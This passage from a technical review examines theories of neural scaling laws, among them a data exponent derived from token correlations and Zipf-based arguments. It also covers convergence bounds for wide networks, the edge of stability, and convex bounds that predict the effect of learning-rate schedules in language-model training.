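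### How far back a model can look

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent without using a worst-case bound or an intrinsic dimension. Their four-step argument starts from the observation that more data lets a model use words from further back in the text.

1. Tokens n places apart are correlated. For example, an opening quotation mark makes a closing one more likely some way on. The strength of the strongest such pattern falls with distance as n^(−ρ).
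2. In a training set of P tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of order 1/√P. A model can detect the real pattern only where n^(−ρ) is larger than this, which is up to a distance of about P^(1/(2ρ)).
3. Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token less uncertain. With n previous tokens known, the remaining uncertainty (the conditional entropy) approaches its final value as n^(−γ).
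4. If the model quickly learns to use everything within its detectable distance, its excess loss equals the excess uncertainty at that distance.

Substituting the distance from step 2 into the rate from step 3 gives

α_D = γ/(2ρ).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured ρ by counting pairs of tokens. They couldn't count all possible contexts to find γ, so they measured how the loss of a well-trained model falls as it is given more of the preceding text. They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style networks from scratch on different amounts of TinyStories, and GPT-2-style networks on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The models were large enough that the amount of data was the main limit on performance.

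| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| ρ | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Measured, first 5 points | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured, all points used | 0.149–0.175 | 0.147–0.161 |

The formula predicts ranges for the two datasets that don't overlap, and none of its constants were fitted to the learning curves. On TinyStories, ten times the data extends the usable context about 3.7-fold and lowers the loss by about 35%. The evidence is limited to two datasets, and the predicted range for WikiText is as wide as the range of exponents that Havrilla and Liao measured. On TinyStories, the measured slope also becomes shallower as the fit includes more points. With all 12 points, the middle of the measured range is 0.162, below the predicted range.

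Cagnetta and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the overall slope, plotting a separate learning curve for each context length n. According to the theory, a model needs about n^(2ρ) training tokens before the n-th previous token becomes useful, and the final loss at that context length is proportional to n^(−γ). When they rescaled the axes by these two quantities, the curves nearly coincided. This is stronger evidence for the mechanism than a matching exponent, because many theories could produce an exponent near 0.15.

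The LLaMA-style model on TinyStories was an exception. Its curves lined up best with ρ between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the 0.88 measured from the text. At ρ = 0.65 the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, yet the model's overall loss followed the original prediction of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

Unavoidable loss is less of a problem here than for Havrilla and Liao. Cagnetta and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the whole loss, but they did so for both γ and the learning curves. If the loss at P tokens equals the uncertainty at the corresponding distance, including the unavoidable part, the two slopes still differ by a factor of 2ρ. The prediction therefore holds over matching ranges of distance and data. Extrapolating to much more data is riskier, because both curves flatten as the loss approaches its minimum.

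The argument also depends on step 4. If a model is slow to learn how to use the context within its reach, that slower learning sets the exponent instead. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this assumption on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the loss fell faster than the formula requires. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. Also, γ/(2ρ) is not a limit for every learner, since convolutional networks beat the corresponding rate on some artificial languages.

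In these experiments, the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens. On WikiText, the correlations fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent might be different for larger training sets. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of over 100,000 tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues don't know whether the same mechanism determines the exponent at that scale.

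The measured exponents also vary between studies of the same text. Cagnetta and colleagues found about 0.15 to 0.19 on TinyStories, while Havrilla and Liao found no exponent above 0.15 on any dataset. The two groups used different training settings, and Cagnetta and colleagues tuned theirs separately for each dataset size. An exponent of 0.185 would correspond to about 9 dimensions in Havrilla and Liao's formula. Checking a claim that a theory is accurate to 0.02 therefore also requires agreement on how to measure the exponent.

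### Word frequencies and fixed exponents

Other theories start from Zipf's law, the observation that word frequencies follow a power law. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives a scaling law from it, via the growth of vocabulary and total entropy with text length. Cagnetta and colleagues object that the construction is highly stylised and may not capture the long-range structure of language. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone. It derives the model's loss from its width, the vocabulary size and the Zipf exponent, and the formula closely matches experiments on WikiText2 and OpenWebText. The formula applies when model size limits performance, so it doesn't compete directly with a prediction about data.

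Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents hardly depend on the data. Language models turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Liu and Gore attribute an exponent of 1/3 to the way gradients shrink when softmax has to produce very uneven probabilities. This exponent applies to training time, and also to the number of tokens when training makes a single pass over the data. They also obtain 1/3 for model size, from separate arguments about width and depth. The data would then affect only the prefactors. They point out that both Chinchilla estimates of the data exponent, 0.28 and 0.37, are close to 1/3.

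A fixed exponent of 1/3 for the excess loss seems to conflict with the different slopes for TinyStories and WikiText, but the unavoidable loss could explain the difference. The whole loss would have a slope of 0.185 on TinyStories if the excess made up 56% of it, and 0.141 on WikiText if the excess made up 42%. The excess should be a larger share on TinyStories, because simple stories are more predictable than encyclopedia articles. But a fixed exponent doesn't explain why Cagnetta and colleagues could line up the curves for different context lengths using correlations measured from the text.

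Liu and Gore's evidence comes from three families of general-purpose language models. In their main fits, they set the exponents to the theoretical values and adjusted only the prefactors and the unavoidable loss, though they report that fits with free exponents also work well. Testing their claim against Cagnetta and colleagues' would require training one architecture on several kinds of text with different values of γ/(2ρ) and estimating the unavoidable loss separately for each.

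## Convergence bounds and the loss curves of language-model training

The bounds discussed so far limit a network's error after training. A convergence bound limits how far training still has to go after T steps, measured by either the gap between the loss and its minimum or the size of the gradient. It usually applies to training loss. But a language model trained on each token about once has nearly the same loss on training and test data, and the number of training steps is proportional to the number of tokens. For such a model, a convergence bound also limits how slowly test loss can fall with more data.

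The most general bounds cover only the gradient. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds L, gradient descent with step size 1/L reaches a point within T steps where

(gradient length)² ≤ 2L · (starting loss − lowest loss)/T.

This holds for non-convex losses too, but the gradient is also small near a bad local minimum. To bound the loss itself, theorists have usually assumed either a very wide network or a convex loss.

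### Width conditions

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, study a network with one hidden layer of m ReLUs. They train only the first layer, using squared loss on n inputs of length 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, the loss after k steps of size η is at most

(1 − ηλ₀/2)^k · starting loss,

provided that η is at most about λ₀/n² and m is at least about n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³). Here λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of an n × n matrix that governs how fast the predictions approach the labels. Its entry for inputs i and j is xᵢ·xⱼ times the probability that a random unit responds to both. It is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

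The proof requires this matrix to stay almost constant during training. The matrix changes when a unit starts or stops responding to an input, so the proof limits these switches by allowing each unit's weight vector to move by only about λ₀/n². Training can move each vector by about n/(λ₀√m), which shrinks as the width m grows because the change in the network's output is spread over more units. This movement is within the allowed distance only if m exceeds about n⁶/λ₀⁴.

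For 50,000 examples, the required width is at least 2.5 × 10²⁹ units, ignoring δ and constant factors, because the diagonal entries of the matrix are all 1/2 and so λ₀ is at most 1/2. One of Zhang and colleagues' perceptrons fitted nearly all of its 50,000 random labels with 512 units. The theorem may require even more width, because λ₀ can be much smaller than 1/2. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, prove only that λ₀ is at least of order φ/n², where φ is the smallest distance between two inputs. If λ₀ has that value and φ = 1, the required width rises to 6 × 10⁶⁵ units.

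For deep ReLU networks, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, prove that gradient descent and SGD reach nearly zero training loss if the width is a large enough polynomial in n, 1/φ and the number of layers L. Zou and Gu state that this required width grows as n²⁴, and they reduce it to n⁸. Noy, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, calculate that even the improved condition would require about 10¹⁷² parameters for a 1,001-layer network trained on ImageNet. They reduce the width to order n²L, but for a surrogate network in which separate random weights determine, before training, which units respond to each input. The trained surrogate can be converted into a ReLU network with the same outputs on the training set, but this doesn't show that ordinary training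 of a ReLU network succeeds at that width.

| Result | Required width | 50,000 examples, ten hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | n²⁴L¹²/φ⁸ | 6 × 10¹²⁴ |
| Zou and Gu | n⁸L¹²/φ⁴ | 4 × 10⁴⁹ |
| Noy and colleagues (surrogate) | n²L | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |

The last column sets φ to 1 and ignores constants and logarithms.

Some of the looseness comes from specific steps in the proofs. Du and colleagues bound the change in the matrix by adding up the absolute changes of all n² entries, as though none of them could cancel. Allen-Zhu and colleagues attribute most of their polynomial factors to a worst-case treatment of the kink in the ReLU. The proofs are still right that extra width helps training. In Du and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 examples, wider networks converged faster and their weights moved less. Extra units helped Safran and Shamir's networks avoid bad local minima.

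The guaranteed convergence rate is as unrealistic as the required width. With λ₀ = 1/2 and η = λ₀/n², halving the loss at this rate takes about 14 billion steps, each a pass through all 50,000 examples. Stability does not require such a small step size. When the matrix barely changes, gradient descent is stable for any η below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is at most n/2, so any η below 4/n, or 0.00008, is safe, and this limit is 400,000 times the step size the theorem allows.

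### The edge of stability

In practice, people use steps so large that the classical guarantee of steady descent fails. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, each gradient descent step of size η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200, and at a curvature of 210 the distance grows by 10% per step, or more than a hundredfold in 50 steps.

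Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness, which is the loss's largest curvature in any direction, while training networks on the full dataset at every step. The sharpness usually rose to 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovered just above it. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. A smaller η doesn't restore the guarantee, because the sharpness then tends to rise to the new, higher limit. The classical theorem therefore doesn't apply here, which is a different problem from giving a loose bound.

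Later work explains why training doesn't diverge. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, use the third-order term of the loss to show that growing oscillations along the sharpest direction push the weights towards lower sharpness, which damps the oscillations. Under assumptions about the loss, gradient descent then roughly follows the path it would take if the sharpness were constrained not to exceed 2/η. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, derive differential equations for the path averaged over the oscillations. The equations match real training runs closely, though the derivation is informal. For logistic regression on separable data, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) give a full proof that very large steps can reach a loss of order 1/T² in T steps, after an unsteady start. None of these results bounds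 the time an ordinary deep network needs to reach a given loss.

### A bound for the last step

Non-smooth convex optimisation avoids the problem by making no assumption about curvature. It requires only that the loss is convex and that the squared length of the stochastic gradient g averages at most G². If x* is the minimum, one step of SGD gives

‖xₜ₊₁ − x*‖² = ‖xₜ − x*‖² − 2η gₜ·(xₜ − x*) + η²‖gₜ‖².

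By convexity, the expected value of gₜ·(xₜ − x*) is at least the excess loss at xₜ. Adding up T steps from a starting distance D gives

average excess loss ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

The first term is the remaining effect of the initial distance, and the second is the noise from the fixed step size. Their sum is smallest at η = D/(G√T), where it equals DG/√T.

This limits the loss of the best weights seen during training, or of the averaged weights, but practitioners usually keep the last ones. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, use a bound for the last weights that Defazio and colleagues had proved in 2023. It covers any schedule. Let the learning rate at step t be γηₜ, where γ is the base rate and ηₜ the schedule, and let Sₖ = ηₖ + … + η_T. Then the excess loss after T steps is at most

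D²/(2γS₁) + (γG²/2) · [ Σₜ ηₜ²/S₁ + Σₖ (ηₖ/Sₖ₊₁) · (ηₖ² + … + η_T²)/Sₖ ],

where k runs from 1 to T − 1. The terms outside the second sum are those of the standard bound. The second sum is the price of keeping the last weights instead of the average. The whole bracket simplifies to

η_T + Σₖ ηₖ²/Sₖ₊₁,

so a step is expensive if it is large compared with the steps still to come. A constant schedule has many such steps near the end, and they add a factor of about √(log T) to the bound. A schedule that decays to zero avoids this.

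Two learning-rate schedules are common for language models. The cosine schedule lowers the rate from its peak to zero along half a cosine wave. Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) holds the rate constant and then lowers it in a final "cooldown". The table compares schedules using formulas from Schaipp and colleagues and from *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (Bu, Xu and Mao, 2026). The calculations leave out warmup and use 50,000 steps.

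| Schedule | Best base rate, in units of D/(G√T) | Bound, in units of DG/√T |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| WSD, cooldown over the last 20% | 0.51 | 2.16 |
| Cosine | 0.97 | 2.06 |
| Linear decay from the start | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Linear decay also matches the best guarantee that any method can give for this class of problems.

### The match with Llama-type models

Schaipp and colleagues computed the bound at every step and compared it with the validation losses of a 210-million-parameter Llama-type model trained with AdamW. The curves have very similar shapes, especially for WSD, whose loss falls slowly during the constant phase and then drops suddenly when cooldown begins. With the WSD settings in the table, the bound is 4.35 when cooldown begins and 2.16 at the end, in the table's units. If the learning rate had stayed constant, the bound would have fallen only to 4.16.

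The bound also reproduces several findings that practitioners had reached by trial and error. The best base rate falls as 1/√T, so a run four times as long needs half the rate. The best base rate for cosine is about twice that for WSD, and the 210-million-parameter runs used 0.001 for cosine and 0.0005 for WSD. Cosine needs a higher peak to cover the same distance because its average rate is half of its peak, while WSD's is 90%. The longest cooldown is best if the base rate is fully tuned, but a shorter one can be better at a fixed base rate, and real runs show both patterns. The bound for cosine is lowest when its half-wave ends exactly with training, which Hoffmann and colleagues had found empirically.

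Schaipp and colleagues then used the bound to choose learning rates. They had tuned WSD for a 50,000-step run and wanted to extend it to 100,000 or 200,000 steps. The bound gave a learning rate for the extra steps of 0.525 times the original for the shorter extension and 0.375 times for the longer one. In models with 124 and 210 million parameters, these rates lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the original rate, and the larger model gained more. Getting the same improvement by training longer would take about 6% more steps in the 100,000-step run and 7% more in the 200,000-step run.

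The theory also implied that switching from a 20% cooldown to linear decay requires about twice the base learning rate. A sweep of learning rates on the 124-million-parameter model confirmed this. Linear decay reached a loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with a 20% cooldown. These gains are small, but they came from a formula that uses no information about the network or the text.

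### What the agreement depends on

The bound can't predict the level of the loss because D and G are unknown for a real model. Schaipp and colleagues set both to 1. Other constant values would rescale the curve and the best base rate without changing the ratios between schedules, so the comparison tests only shapes and ratios.

When Schaipp and colleagues repeated their simulations with the standard bound on the best weights so far, the result didn't resemble real loss curves. For the WSD run above, that bound is lower than the bound for the last weights, but it falls gradually from 1.47 to 1.33 during cooldown, with no sudden drop. There is good reason to prefer the bound for the last weights, since the measured curves show the loss of the current weights, but Schaipp and colleagues had seen the curves before making the comparison.

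The drop also requires gradients that don't vanish. When Schaipp and colleagues let G shrink during training as t^(−1/2) or 1/t, the sudden drop disappeared and WSD's bound became clearly better than cosine's. Constant G is plausible when each step uses a small random batch, because noise keeps the gradients large, but the theory doesn't explain this assumption.

An upper bound might have the right shape by accident. To check, Schaipp and colleagues computed worst-case convex losses numerically for runs of 60 steps, and the drop appeared there too. However, the worst loss function may differ at each step, like the changing worst distributions behind the VC bound. Their more convincing evidence comes from running gradient descent on a fixed convex problem with only two weights, minimising the largest error among 20 linear equations. The loss again dropped during cooldown, so the drop doesn't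 require a neural network or a non-convex loss.

It is still unclear why a theorem about SGD on convex losses should describe AdamW on a transformer, and Schaipp and colleagues say they have no explanation. One clue is that the derivation uses convexity only at the points training visits. *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-Convex Path* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2019) checked the required inequality between the current weights and the end point for three networks trained with plain SGD. Summed over each epoch, the inequality held throughout training on MNIST, and after the first few epochs on CIFAR-10. But the paper used each run's final weights as the minimum, which favours a positive result. It also didn't test a similar inequality between pairs of points along the path, which the bound for the last weights also needs.

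### Fitting the constants

Bu and colleagues fitted D, G and the lowest loss in the bound to the first half of a training run, then used the bound to predict the second half. For ResNet18 on ImageNet and a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, with several schedules and optimisers, the predictions had an R² of at least 0.95. When a model overfits badly, the bound still predicts its training loss but not its test loss, as one would expect from a convergence bound.

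For the final loss of a run with a decaying schedule, the formula becomes

loss ≈ L∞ + Q/√T,

where L∞ and Q depend on the model size. Bu and colleagues found a good fit in their own GPT-2 runs of up to 7 billion parameters. They also applied it to the Chinchilla runs of Hoffmann and colleagues. For each of 15 model sizes, R² was at least 0.978.

This is weaker evidence for the exponent 1/2 than it seems, because each fit has its own L∞ and covers at most ten training lengths. If the loss fell with the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.37, a straight line against 1/√T would still have an R² above 0.99 over a 64-fold range of training lengths. The two laws differ more in extrapolation. For a model with 2 billion parameters, Bu and colleagues' fit gives a loss of 2.18 with unlimited data, and the refitted Chinchilla law gives about 2.10. Convexity alone doesn't determine the exponent either,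 since linear regression is convex and the exponent for one-pass SGD on it depends on the data.

*ScheduleFree+* (2026) makes a stronger claim for a method that averages the weights during training instead of lowering the learning rate. It argues that after an initial phase the loss should follow the worst-case rate of 1/√t very closely, and it shows such a fit for the last 75% of a run with a 2-billion-parameter model. The relevant bound here is the standard one for averaged weights, but the evidence is again a fitted curve, with an offset added for the early phase.

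The predicted scaling of the learning rate can be checked more directly, and the evidence is mixed. Bu and colleagues list earlier studies in which the best rate fell as T^(−α), with α ranging from 0.125 to 0.70, and others whose rules did not depend on T. However, *Universal scaling law* (2026) reports that Microsoft AI confirmed the 1/√T rule empirically for mixture-of-experts models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters.

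### When the bound picks the wrong schedule

In *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules*, Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova (2026) trained language models with 124 and 720 million parameters, using Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser. WSD ended with a lower loss than cosine at both sizes and with both optimisers. The bound of Schaipp and colleagues incorrectly predicts that cosine will do slightly better, as shown in the table above.

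Their explanation is that normalisation layers make the length of many weight vectors almost irrelevant to the output, so it is more useful to measure a step by the angle it turns the weights. For plain gradient descent, this angle is roughly proportional to η/‖x‖², and for Adam and Muon, to the size of the update divided by ‖x‖. If the weights grow to twice their length while the updates stay the same size, each step turns them half as far. Under WSD, the turning therefore slows as the weights grow, even while the learning rate is constant.

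Graldi and colleagues also point out that no loss can be both convex and independent of the weights' length unless it is constant. They prove a new bound for losses that are convex along the shortest paths on part of a sphere. It depends on the schedule in the same way as the earlier bound, with turning coefficients in place of learning rates. When they calculated the bound using the turning predicted from models of weight growth, it correctly ranked WSD ahead of cosine.

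An experiment with Hyperball, a method that fixes the length of each weight matrix, also supports this explanation. With Hyperball, the learning rate directly controls the turning, so both bounds predict that linear decay and cosine will beat WSD, and they did. Graldi and colleagues also designed a learning-rate schedule to produce the turning that minimises their bound. For both Adam and Muon, it beat tuned linear, cosine and WSD schedules in all three random repetitions. Unlike those of Schaipp and colleagues, these runs had no weight decay to slow the growth of the weights, so the advantage may be smaller in ordinary training. The new bound assumes a form of convexity that real networks lack, and Graldi and colleagues do not explain why it predicts so well.
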